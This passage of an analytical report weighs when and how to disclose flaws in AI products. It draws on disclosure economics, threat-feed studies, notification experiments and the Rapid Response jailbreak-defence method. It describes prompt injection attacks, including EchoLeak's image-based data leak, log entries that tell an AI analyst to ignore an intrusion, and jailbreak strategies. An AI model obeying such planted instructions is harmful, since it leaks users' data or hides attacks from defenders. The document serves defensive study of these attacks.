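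OWASP released the third edition of its language-model list on 4 August 2026. SC Media gives the top three as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving an AI system more power to act than is safe). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to ReversingLabs, another security vendor, 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort.

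Voters again ranked prompt injection first, even though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) points out that the records contained relatively few cases of it. The voters may be right, because a successful injection can leave little trace and victims have no reason to publicise it. Or they may overrate the danger because they have seen so many demonstrations by security vendors.

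The incident data cannot settle this, because vulnerability databases record only what people have published. EchoLeak has an entry in one although Microsoft knew of no affected customers, while a company that loses data to the same technique and does not disclose it goes uncounted. When the vote and the data match, both may reflect the same publicity. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, says in a statement released by OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that they match most clearly on excessive agency, and he advises companies to limit what a fooled agent can reach. Zenity supports the project and sells protection for agents. The advice is still sensible, and a company can follow much of it by removing permissions, without buying anything.

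### Purchasing and briefings

A buyer choosing between AI products needs results from the same test for named products and versions. Unit 42 withheld the names of the products in its jailbreak study. 0DIN names the models it scores, but a model's score may not apply to a product that adds its own filters.

Surveys offer only indirect evidence that buyers use such research. Vigilance Security Magazine reports that 65% of more than 600 professionals surveyed used threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) to guide purchases of security technology. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, ran the survey, and the question was about security tools rather than AI products.

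The share of organisations that assess the AI risks of their suppliers rose from 57% in 2025 to 69% in 2026, while the share that trust vendors to manage their own AI risks without an audit rose from 27% to 47%. Bromiley concludes that many of the assessments must be form-filling. Some companies may instead examine their riskier suppliers and trust the rest, but either way buyers often won't question a vendor closely about a published flaw. A buyer could ask a supplier to demonstrate how its assistant handles each item on the OWASP list, but the surveys do not document anyone making this a condition of purchase.

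Briefings to management require the least technical detail. Executives need to know who was attacked, what the attack cost and whether their own company is exposed. Forrester tells security chiefs to use AI vendors' reports as "ammo" for larger budgets, though this too is advice, not evidence of what they do. Larger budgets could lead to better protection, or to more spending on whatever the latest report made frightening. In the 2026 SANS survey, 91% of security chiefs valued threat intelligence, but only 26% said it drove their decisions.

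### What threat data covers

Researchers have studied feeds of indicators much more closely than the other routes, because they can collect the feeds and compare them. In 2019, Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight feeds of file fingerprints, collected mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. One of their measures was how much each feed offered that the others did not:

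exclusive contribution = entries found only in this feed ÷ all entries in this feed

Among addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. For malware, botnets, spam and exploits, the figure was over 97%. This could mean that each feed is a valuable supplement to the rest, or that all of them miss most of what happens.

The team could check how many scanning addresses the scan feeds caught by using a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses, where unexpected traffic usually comes from someone scanning. In three months it recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the scan feeds together contained less than 2% of them, and only around 10% of the larger scanners. Some feeds also mistakenly listed addresses belonging to GitHub and Dropbox, so a company that automatically blocked every entry would have cut its staff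 off from ordinary services.

The feeds in that study were free or fairly cheap. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, examined two market leaders in a segment where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Licences forbid customers to share such data, so one of the researchers took an internship at a company that subscribed to both. The two vendors claimed to track 22 of the same attacker groups, yet on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second to list it was on average more than a month behind the first, although this average is based on only 44 cases.

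The researchers also interviewed 14 professionals whose organisations bought threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Thirteen used it to detect attacks on their networks, nine to keep a general picture of the threats they faced and five to inform business decisions. Only three mentioned using it for security engineering, which includes deciding what to patch.

Poor coverage bothered the defenders interviewed less than one might expect. They preferred small feeds with few false alarms because their analysts had little time, and all of them valued context that helped explain an alert. One head of security operations said that a paid source had "negative value" because checking its alarms took so long. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest that publishers may help defenders more by explaining a few indicators well than by listing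 many without context.

Free sources seldom provide that explanation in a form that software can use. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covers about 6.4 million unique items collected from ten public sources between October 2014 and April 2023, all in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule for detecting the attack. More than half held their information in ordinary prose, so someone had to read it and extract the useful parts. The study also found that 19% of the data on threat actors was wrong.

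Some kinds of data were shared faster than others. About 72% of malicious web addresses appeared in the shared data on or before the day they reached VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and links. File fingerprints took much longer to appear. Only two of the sources contained the original sample of WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, and they listed it 96 and 109 days after its first detection. By then a fingerprint was more useful for investigating the attack than for blocking it.

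That paper cannot answer the question in its subtitle, whether sharing "really" helps. All three studies measured what was in the data, not how many attacks it prevented. A lucky subscriber might still stop a serious attack using a feed with 2% coverage, and a company that ignores its feed gets no benefit even if the coverage is perfect. To measure prevented attacks, researchers would have to compare similar organisations with and without the data.

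The data also predates most published research on attacks against AI systems. The same limits probably apply to the addresses and domains in AI vendors' misuse reports, since these are the same kind of indicator. We can infer less from these limits about descriptions of prompt injection, which defenders use to redesign or test a system.

Some evidence suggests that sharing threat data adds more when the subject is new. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat) studied a volunteer community that shared data on attacks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing abuse-detection services had already identified 58.4% of the web domains on the community's blocklist when they were listed, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. Established feeds might be similarly slow to cover attacks on AI agents, though nobody has measured this.

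### What practitioners report

Surveys cover more of the ways defenders use published research than studies of threat feeds do. In SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (2025), 90% of respondents collected threat intelligence from outside their organisation, 77% used it to hunt for intruders and 86% used ATT&CK. The 489 respondents work in threat intelligence and are much more likely than other security staff to use such material, so 86% is not the share of all companies that use ATT&CK.

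The SANS Institute survey published a year later had 401 respondents in addition to the 67 security chiefs. The most common use of threat intelligence was security operations, the daily work of monitoring and responding to alerts, at 71%. Most formal threat intelligence teams had fewer than four full-time staff, and 44% of respondents named lack of time as a main obstacle. Teams that small will probably not rebuild an attack from a forty-page report, even a good one.

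Companies that sell threat intelligence often sponsor these surveys. Sponsors of the 2026 survey included two such companies, Intel 471 and SOCRadar. Sponsorship need not produce flattering results, as shown by the finding that only 26% of security chiefs let threat intelligence drive their decisions. But vendors can use even a poor result to promote their products. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a separate survey of security operations centres, found that 80% of the centres used threat intelligence in operations but 26% used it for budget decisions. The survey had 444 respondents, of whom only about 150 completed the threat intelligence section. Dataminr, which sells threat information, presents SANS Institute's result on its website as "directly relevant to Dataminr's positioning".

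Bromiley's survey, from July 2026, has the most direct question about AI threats. Backslash Security, a security vendor, sponsored it, and all 536 respondents worked for organisations that used AI or planned to. In the past year, 45% had seen a confirmed AI-enabled attack and another 33% had suspected one. Asked to choose the three defences that had worked best against AI threats, 48% picked behavioural detection, 45% user training and 12% threat intelligence, the lowest score of any defence named.

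This result may understate the value of published research because the survey options overlap. People who write behavioural rules and training courses often learn about new attacks from published reports, and a respondent who credits the rule has no reason to credit the report as well. The question also asked for respondents' opinions about what worked, and few are likely to have tested one defence against another. Better evidence would trace individual rules and patches to the reports that prompted them. Many teams could not supply it, since 49% of the programmes in the 2026 threat intelligence survey did not systematically collect feedback on whether their work was effective.

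## What theory predicts about publishing and sharing flaws

Little has been measured so far, but theory helps identify what to measure. Economists and security researchers began to model disclosure in the early 2000s, when most customers installed software on their own machines and patched it slowly. Some of their conclusions depend on slow patching and don't carry over to an AI product that the vendor can change overnight.

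### Setting a deadline

When a vendor leaves a flaw unpatched, its customers bear much of the loss. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) base their model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* on this problem. In the model, a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period during which it will keep the flaw secret. The vendor then decides when to release a patch, weighing the cost of working faster against the share of its customers' losses that it bears itself, for instance through lost business.

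Without outside pressure, a vendor patches later than would be best for everyone. Disclosing a flaw before the patch is ready would increase customers' losses, including the share the vendor bears, so a shorter protected period before disclosure gives the vendor a reason to patch faster. The best deadline is therefore shorter than the vendor would like, but it need not be zero, since publishing before the patch exposes every customer. A longer period does not always produce a better patch.

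The threat of publication only works on a vendor that knows about the deadline and expects to lose something by missing it. Microsoft did not consider the leak Checkmarx found in Copilot Chat a vulnerability, so a deadline would probably have put little pressure on it beyond the prospect of embarrassment. If several products share a flaw but the finder tells only one vendor, the others get no protected period.

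### Whether finding flaws uses up the supply

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, leaves pressure on vendors out of the model, for want of good evidence that it works, and reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Let C_pub be the damage that attackers do once a flaw is public, and C_priv the damage that a few of them do while they alone know about it. Let p_r be the probability that attackers rediscover a flaw that the finder keeps quiet about. A finder who discloses the flaw causes C_pub for certain, because many customers patch late even when a fix is available. A finder who says nothing leaves an expected loss of p_r (C_priv + C_pub). Disclosure therefore reduces the damage only if

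p_r (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private attacks do half as much damage as public ones, for example, p_r has to exceed two-thirds.

Rescorla estimated p_r, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw, from the rate at which people find flaws. If a program contains only a few flaws, each discovery leaves noticeably fewer, so discoveries should slow down and any particular flaw will probably be found again. If the supply is practically endless, discoveries continue at the same rate and two people seldom find the same flaw. Rescorla found no clear slowdown as four operating systems aged. Even pooling 1,391 flaws from a public database, which exaggerates any slowdown, gave an average wait of 48.6 months before someone finds a given flaw.

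Rescorla also discounts later losses, since most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. At discount rates of 3% to 12% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if a flaw does about 12% to 52% more damage when attackers find it first than when a researcher does. Rescorla thought this unlikely and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from attacks.

Critics attacked the low value of p_r. Cramer (2004), replying on the Bugtraq mailing list, objected to deriving it from the large number of bugs and the small number found so far. Another critic said that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla answered that the extent of independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, did find signs of depletion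 in the operating system OpenBSD, though in a later analysis of more data, the depletion began later and was slower.

The model also fits hosted AI products badly, for a different reason. Most of C_pub comes from customers who have not yet patched. Rescorla acknowledged that fixing a flaw without disclosing it would change the calculation, but wasn't sure that vendors could hide a fix from attackers who reverse-engineer the new version of a program. The vendor of a hosted assistant never gives attackers the program, and it can protect every user before anyone publishes the flaw. C_pub may therefore be close to zero for that product, but it remains high for other vendors' products with the same flaw and for AI software that customers install themselves.

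Rescorla also limits the argument to routine new examples of known kinds of flaw. Research that reveals a new kind may be worth publishing whichever of these numbers is right, because defenders learn from it where to look.

### Why competitors share too little

Security vendors and independent researchers have good reason to publicise a flaw that affects many products, since it earns them more attention than a flaw in just one. An AI vendor that finds a flaw in its own product and suspects its rivals have it too has different incentives.

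Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. A share θ of what each firm learns, between 0 and 1, reaches the other. Firm 1's expected cost is

P(x₁, θ₂x₂) L + x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' spending, P is the probability of a breach at firm 1 and L is the loss from one. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then cuts its spending to about $6.7 million and gets the remaining $3.3 million of protection from the other. Both save money, but neither is any safer.

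That result is a problem for the view that sharing raises the security baseline. Under other assumptions about how a firm's own knowledge combines with its partner's, sharing does make firms safer. In one numerical example, however, a firm cuts its spending so far that its probability of a breach rises slightly, from 0.00185 to 0.00194. Sharing lowers the firms' total costs in every version, even when it does not improve their security.

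All this assumes that someone enforces the sharing. If the firms choose for themselves, neither shares anything, because the more one firm reveals, the less its partner spends on its own research, and the less the first firm can get back. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a sharing organisation could charge each member for the losses the others suffer, less a fixed sum, so that every firm would want to reduce the total. To set the charges, it would need to know each member's chance of a breach and the likely loss, which companies may well refuse to reveal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, they already withhold information because they fear breaking privacy or antitrust law, helping competitors and hurting their sales or share price.

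Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more hopeful because their model includes customers. Two firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then compete on price. Sharing risks leaking news of a firm's breaches and driving customers away. But it also makes customers more confident in the other firm's security, so that firm can raise its prices, and both firms face less pressure to cut theirs.

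Under these conditions, when one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing and investing more. The effect is strongest where products are close substitutes, because price competition is fiercest there. Firms still never share everything, since the risk of leaks eventually outweighs the gain, and a public body would have to offer further incentives to reach the level of sharing that is best for society.

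The two papers disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about customers. If sharing does not make customers more confident in the other firm, Gal-Or and Ghose also predict no sharing. For AI vendors, the prediction depends on whether businesses feel safer when they hear that vendors are cooperating on a flaw, or conclude that every chatbot is unsafe. Neither paper has data on this.

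Free-riding should matter less when an outsider reports the flaw, because the vendor hasn't paid for the discovery and forwarding the report to rivals takes little effort. The vendor may still worry about publicity or see no benefit in forwarding it.

### Which attackers and defenders gain

This section has so far treated a flaw as either secret or public, but attackers differ in what they can do with a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine the related question of whether publishing AI research, such as a system that writes convincing fake news, helps people misuse it more than it helps others guard against misuse.

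Publication helps attackers most when they could not have obtained the knowledge otherwise but can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Experts are above it because they can discover the knowledge themselves, and beginners are below it because they cannot apply what they read. Publishing working code extends the zone to people with very little skill.

Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something new from it, if more people then work on a solution, and if a solution exists that can be spread easily. Ordinary software flaws fit these conditions well, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Flaws in door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Shevlane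 and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to be more like the lock flaw, because it exploits social habits that nobody can patch. They give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone.

AI products have both kinds of flaw. Microsoft could centrally close the image route that EchoLeak used. A language model's tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads is more like the master key, because it is part of what makes the product useful.

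In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of the security vendor Rapid7 argues for publishing working attack code even though AI helps attackers adapt it. He says capable attackers will write their own code anyway, so withholding it mainly hurts defenders, who need it to test their detection. AI can also turn published code into detection rules within seconds.

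McKee's own example suggests that published code can help attackers. In December 2025 attackers used public code that exploited React2Shell, a flaw in a common tool for building web applications, to target more than 50 organisations within hours. Some of them may have been able to write the code themselves, but McKee concedes that unskilled attackers run published code they don't understand. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers. Even if a model writes a detection rule quickly, the rule protects only the organisations that install it.

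### One flaw in eight products

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. Suppose eight AI products share a flaw, the same number that one CERT/CC note on jailbreaks covered. Each month that one product remains unfixed counts as one product-month of exposure. Let q be the share of product-months under secrecy in which attackers already know the flaw, and assume that every product-month in which they know it causes the same damage. The repair times here are illustrative.

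If the finder privately tells one vendor, that vendor fixes its product in 3 months, while the other seven products stay vulnerable for 12. The total exposure is 3 + 7 × 12 = 87 product-months, and the loss is 87q. If the finder publishes immediately, attackers know about the flaw throughout, but the publicity gets all eight vendors to fix it within 2 months, so the loss is 8 × 2 = 16. Immediate publication is better than telling one vendor if 87q is more than 16, or q is above about 0.18.

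The finder could also tell all eight vendors privately. If each takes 3 months, the loss is 24q. This is always better than telling one vendor, and better than immediate publication if q is below two-thirds.

Aim told one vendor about EchoLeak, waited for the fix and then published. In the example, this approach would leave all eight products vulnerable for 3 months while the flaw is secret and seven of them vulnerable for another 2 months after it becomes public, for a loss of 24q + 14.

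| What the finder does | Loss | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells one vendor and never publishes | 87q | 8.7 | 43.5 | 78.3 |
| Tells one vendor and publishes after its fix | 24q + 14 | 16.4 | 26 | 35.6 |
| Publishes immediately | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Tells all eight vendors privately | 24q | 2.4 | 12 | 21.6 |

Telling one vendor and publishing after its fix is never the best choice with these numbers. It protects that vendor's customers but leaves everyone else exposed, both before and after the flaw becomes public. The practice makes sense when a flaw affects only one product, which the finder may believe is the case.

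Telling all eight vendors works less well if a larger group is more likely to leak the secret. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a hacker who intercepted documents from CERT about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list. In the example, telling all eight is still better than telling one unless it multiplies q by more than about 3.6.

A published flaw may also attract more attackers than a secret one, as Rescorla assumes. If a publicly known flaw does one and a half times as much damage per month as a privately known one, the loss from immediate publication rises from 16 to 24. Telling all eight privately is then better for any q below 1. Immediate publication is therefore better only if q is high and vendors respond much faster to publicity than to a private report.

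### Flaws that nobody can fix

If a flaw has no fix, users stay exposed indefinitely and have to protect themselves. Suppose the loss is 1 when attackers know the flaw and users take no precautions. If the flaw is kept secret, the expected loss is q, which is below 1 because attackers may not know about it. Publication tells attackers about the flaw, but it also lets users take precautions, such as not letting an assistant send email, that reduce the loss to m. Publication helps only if m is smaller than q. People who disagree about publishing prompt injections often have different guesses for m and q.

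Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) that researchers should not have to report every working prompt privately. When a vendor blocks one, he says, users wrongly believe the problem is gone, but another turns up, often the same day. He compares the prompts to malware, which researchers share openly instead of reporting each new variant to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system. He thinks researchers should still report mistakes in an agent's architecture to the vendor.

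This amounts to saying that q is high, because attackers can easily find another prompt, and that vivid demonstrations lower m by persuading users to limit what their agents may do. However, prompts are harder to share safely than malware, which weakens the comparison between them. As Bargury notes, researchers share the malware's fingerprint, which lets defenders recognise a file without giving anyone the means to run it. Prompts have no equally safe substitute, because changing a single word would defeat a fingerprint, and publishing the prompt itself gives attackers something they can use.

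Disesdi Susanna Cox took the opposite view in a November 2025 newsletter, quoted at length in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (Miessler, 2025). Cox argues that publishing successful prompts makes nobody safer, because even a system hardened against 50,000 prompts remains open to almost endless variations. Attackers can take one published prompt and vary it until it works on a new target. This implies an m close to 1. If m were exactly 1, publication could not reduce the loss at any value of q.

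Miessler disputes both numbers. He argues that imperfect defences still matter, and that stopping 50% to 90% of attacks would be a substantial gain. If defences stopped 50%, m would be 0.5 and publication would help if q were above 0.5. If they stopped 90%, m would be 0.1 and q would only need to be above 0.1. He also thinks serious attackers already know how to automate the search for prompts, which would make q high.

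The 50% to 90% figure was not measured, and it overstates what publication contributes. Only the precautions that users take because of the publication should lower m, and a company that has already restricted its assistant gains little from seeing one more prompt. Miessler also compares the dispute to the one over Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made attacks, and says that research by his AI system suggested that information helps defenders more than attackers. But the system mostly had AI agents analyse the arguments for each side, which is weaker evidence than a count of attacks.

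Both authors also have commercial interests in the subject. Miessler works in AI security testing, and Cox's *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (2026) advertised a new course in AI threat modelling.

They are partly arguing about different things. Miessler says the testers he knows publish techniques but withhold the exact prompts that worked against a client. For such prompts, q is probably low, since few attackers have them, and m is close to 1, since other users learn little from the wording. Cox is right about these prompts. For a general technique, q is likely to be higher, and a description may be enough to help other companies redesign their products. Publishing techniques and withholding prompts therefore fits both arguments fairly well.

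Thacker argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that the flaw can usually be fixed. He estimates that in about 95% of cases, the real problem is what the product lets the model do after an injection. If an attacker can leak data through the address of an image, the vendor can restrict which images the product loads. If the attacker gets an assistant to email the data out, the vendor can require the user to approve each outgoing message.

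Thacker bases the 95% on his experience as a bug hunter, not a count, but EchoLeak is a good example of what he means. Where he is right, the calculation for eight products applies, and it favours telling all the vendors privately unless q is high. The fixes still have drawbacks, since users who must approve every message may soon approve them without reading.

In the remaining cases, the protection is the model's own judgement. Thacker imagines an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts, and an attacker who writes text into the logs telling it to ignore the intrusion. Having a person check every log would make the AI analyst pointless. Bargury's case for publication is strongest here, because customers deciding whether to buy such a product need to know about the weakness, and the vendor can't remove it for them.

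### How soon someone else finds the same flaw

The value of q depends on how quickly attackers find a flaw and how long the secret has to last. Suppose that they are equally likely to find it in any month, with an average wait of w months, and that secrecy lasts T months. Then

q = 1 − (w/T)(1 − e^(−T/w))

With Rescorla's average wait of 48.6 months, q is about 0.11 over a year. At that value, even telling one vendor and never publishing would do less harm than immediate publication in the eight-product example.

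If AI reduced the average wait to one month, q would be about 0.92 over a year and 0.68 over three months. Telling all eight vendors privately would then be roughly as good as publishing immediately, with losses of 16.4 and 16. Over a two-week embargo, q would be only about 0.20. Fast rediscovery is therefore a strong argument against long embargoes but a weak one against short ones. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a vendor, its users and a hacker, and its result is compatible with this one, because disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker needs few resources to search for unknown flaws.

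Prompt injection is a real case of rediscovery. The AI security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, after finding that it could inject instructions into a classification task on GPT-3. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) made the report public on 22 September, but the attack was already in the news by then, so it had stayed secret for at most 142 days.

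Attackers certainly could have known from then on, and may have known earlier. If secrecy had been meant to last a year, q would have been at least 0.6. A year is too short a period to use, since nobody has found a complete fix. Over four years, 142 days is less than a tenth of the exposure, which puts q above 0.9. Keeping a basic and lasting weakness secret delays attackers for only a small part of the time the weakness remains.

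Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of this reasoning. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do, rather than excuse a publication because someone else would soon publish the same thing. If every researcher had kept quiet about prompt injection, attackers might have taken longer to learn of it. But the attack required only typing instructions where a program expected data, so it's hard to believe attackers would have missed it for years.

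In April 2026, maintainers of open-source software debated whether AI had made embargoes pointless for ordinary bugs too. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large projects, opened the discussion on the oss-security mailing list. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any bug a researcher had found with a language model. He also worried that AI companies train their models on users' prompts, so a secret bug described in one user's prompt might appear in the model's answers to another user.

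Dahlman (2026), replying on the same list, thought the chance of rediscovery depends on the cost of the search. If someone found the bug by running a small model on a home computer, many others could do the same. If Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars on the search, far fewer could. He was less concerned about leaks through training, since bugs reported to those lists may stay secret for at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a new model.

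Stanley's summary of the replies (2026) put the delay before new data reaches a model at about six months, longer than the 90-day maximum embargo for his projects. He didn't trust every AI company to remain that slow. Some colleagues had also argued that public AI services were too slow and expensive to make rediscovery trivial, but that argument weakens as the same search becomes cheaper.

The two men also disagreed about whether publication speeds up repairs. Dahlman argued that dropping an embargo fixes nothing and only interrupts overworked developers. Stanley wrote a day later that his projects had so many reports that people were breaking embargoes by accident, and that public reports would let more volunteers help with fixes. If Dahlman is right, the embargo is better even when q is high. With eight products and three months to fix them either way, the loss is 24 with immediate publication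 and 24q with an embargo.

Stanley concluded that maintainers should avoid embargoes unless they are necessary and be careful about using public AI services to write fixes for secret bugs. His argument about volunteers works for open-source software, where any competent programmer can propose a patch. Outsiders can't patch a hosted AI assistant, so publishing a flaw in one would attract more attackers without bringing in volunteers to help fix it.

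## What controlled experiments show

A controlled experiment can estimate what would have happened without a warning. Researchers warn one group about a security problem, do not warn a similar group, and compare the two. If they assign the groups at random, a large difference is probably due to the warning. The experiments with real organisations concern ordinary internet security, while those on AI mostly test software defences rather than the companies that run them.

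### Warning operators about Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that many websites use, let attackers read a server's memory, which could contain the site's secret keys. It became public on 7 April 2014 and received enormous publicity. Most of the biggest sites patched within a day, but more than two weeks later a scan of the internet still found 588,686 vulnerable machines.

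A team that included researchers at the University of Michigan ran an experiment on these machines. It excluded devices that their owners probably couldn't patch, then looked up the address for abuse complaints at each remaining network. The team randomly split the resulting 4,648 contacts into two groups. On 28 April, it emailed the first group a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a recovery guide. The second group served as the control until 7 May, when it received the same email.

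Within 24 hours, 20.6% of the first group to be emailed had begun to patch, against 10.8% of the control group. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The control group caught up after it was emailed too, and both groups levelled off at about 57%. These figures somewhat overstate how much was patched, because the team counted a contact as soon as it had patched a single machine on its list.

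Everyone in the control group could have read about Heartbleed in the news, so the experiment measured what a private notice adds to publicity. The team also surveyed operators who had replied positively, and all 17 who answered already knew about the flaw and had started repairs. They mostly said that they did not directly control the remaining vulnerable machines or that their own scans had missed them. The email apparently helped by telling operators which machines to fix. Similarly, a company that has read about prompt injection may still need someone to tell it which of its assistants is exposed.

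Many repairs also remained unfinished after the publicity. Besides patching, operators were supposed to replace their security certificates in case attackers had already stolen the keys. Among popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% patched within a month but only about 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept the same secret key, which made the replacement useless.

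### Reaching the right person

In 2016, a team that included researchers from two University of California campuses notified thousands of parties about security problems less well known than Heartbleed, including industrial control systems exposed to the internet and machines that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. The team varied whom it contacted and how much the message explained. Emailing the network's own contact directly, with the details in the message itself, worked best, but most recipients still did nothing.

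Many warnings never reach anyone. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes a campaign to notify the owners of vulnerable websites from a data set of over 44,000. The researchers sent 35,832 reports, but only 2,064 (5.8%) were received. About 40% of owners who read a report fixed the problem. After a month, 74.5% of the web applications were still exploitable, and the fix rate was only marginally better than in the control group.

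The 40% figure probably overstates the effect of reading a report. The researchers controlled who was sent a report but not who opened it, and people who read security emails may be more likely to make repairs anyway. Even if reading caused all of those repairs, the campaign would have produced only about 800 repairs from nearly 36,000 reports.

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, ran a further experiment on more than 24,000 domains to find out why notices achieve so little. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, write that it is hard to find the right party and to give it a reason to act. They therefore studied a stronger measure, quarantining the vulnerable machine until its owner fixes it. Finding the right party has probably become harder since then. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports that the numbers of flaws and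 affected parties are rising, and that reliable contact details for all those parties are difficult to find.

Flaws in leading AI models are easier to report, because there are perhaps a dozen vendors and most have a reporting channel. But a report may still not reach the right people at the company, as Aim found with EchoLeak. The experience with websites is probably a better guide to reaching the thousands of companies that run open models on their own servers.

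### Public exposure

A company can ignore a private notice without consequence, but public exposure may damage its reputation. Researchers have tested the difference using the volume of spam that organisations send. Outsiders can use this as a rough measure of security because an organisation that sends a lot of spam has often lost control of some of its computers to criminals.

*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised trial with 7,919 US organisations. The researchers privately sent some organisations a report comparing their spam with that of others in their industry. For others, they also published the results. Only the reports combined with publicity had a clear effect, which was concentrated among the organisations that had originally sent the most spam.

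The other trials in this line of work cannot separate the effect of private notification from that of publication. *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* covers 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions. The 631 firms in the treatment group received emails about their security ranking and appeared on a public website. Their spam fell significantly compared with the control group, but either the emails or the website could have been responsible. *Improving Internet Security Through Social Information and Social Comparison* describes an earlier quasi-experiment with 1,718 networks in eight countries, in which researchers regularly published the names of the worst offenders. The researchers did not assign the groups at random, so other differences between them may have affected the result.

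The trial by He and colleagues is good evidence that publicity can prompt organisations to act when a private message does not. But a spam ranking embarrasses a company without teaching attackers anything new. A published jailbreak also teaches attackers, so the trial measures the benefit of exposure but not its main harm.

The nearest equivalent in AI to the spam rankings would be a regular ranking of named products that withholds the prompts used to test them. 0DIN's public scores for named models come fairly close. Unit 42's results don't put the same pressure on vendors because they don't name the products. A report on a single product is also less like the spam rankings, because readers can't tell whether rival products are better.

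### Training a defence on a few examples

Experiments on AI defences address a narrower question, which is whether a defender who has seen an attack can stop similar ones. The best-known design comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that no defence would stop every jailbreak, so a vendor should aim to notice new ones quickly and adapt.

1. The defender sees one successful example of each jailbreak strategy. The benchmark contained six strategies, such as writing a harmful request in code or leading up to it gradually over a conversation.
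2. A language model summarises how the example works and writes similar prompts for other harmful goals. The team called this step proliferation and made 1,000 attempts at it for each strategy.
3. The defender uses these prompts, along with an equal number of harmless ones, to retrain a guard, which is a smaller model that screens requests before the main model answers. The defender then adjusts the guard's threshold so that it does not simply refuse more of everything.
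4. The team tests the guard on new attacks that use the same strategies, on altered versions of those strategies and on ordinary requests from users.

The method cut the success rate by 99.6% on new attacks using the same strategies, averaged over three main models, and by 93.6% on altered versions. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

Proliferation accounted for much of the improvement. When the team retrained the guard only on the single examples, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average. With all the generated prompts, the rate fell to about 1.3%. A simpler defence, in which a model wrote text patterns to match the known attacks, also did well against the original strategies but was much less effective against the altered ones.

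Peng and colleagues call the altered versions "out-of-distribution", but they were more familiar to the guard than that term suggests. In one case the guard had seen requests written in two kinds of code and then faced a third. Every test used a strategy of which the guard had already seen at least one example. The 93.6% is therefore evidence that defenders can block variants of known attacks before seeing them, but it is little evidence that they can block a new type of attack.

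The experiment also supports private reporting more directly than publishing. A vendor needs only one working example, and a private report through a bug bounty can supply it. Publication mainly helps vendors that did not receive the report, and only if they can obtain or reconstruct a working prompt. A public description that leaves out the prompt, such as 0DIN's free entries, would give them less to train on.

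### How long the training lasts

A jailbreak detector trained only once becomes outdated as attackers change their prompts. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

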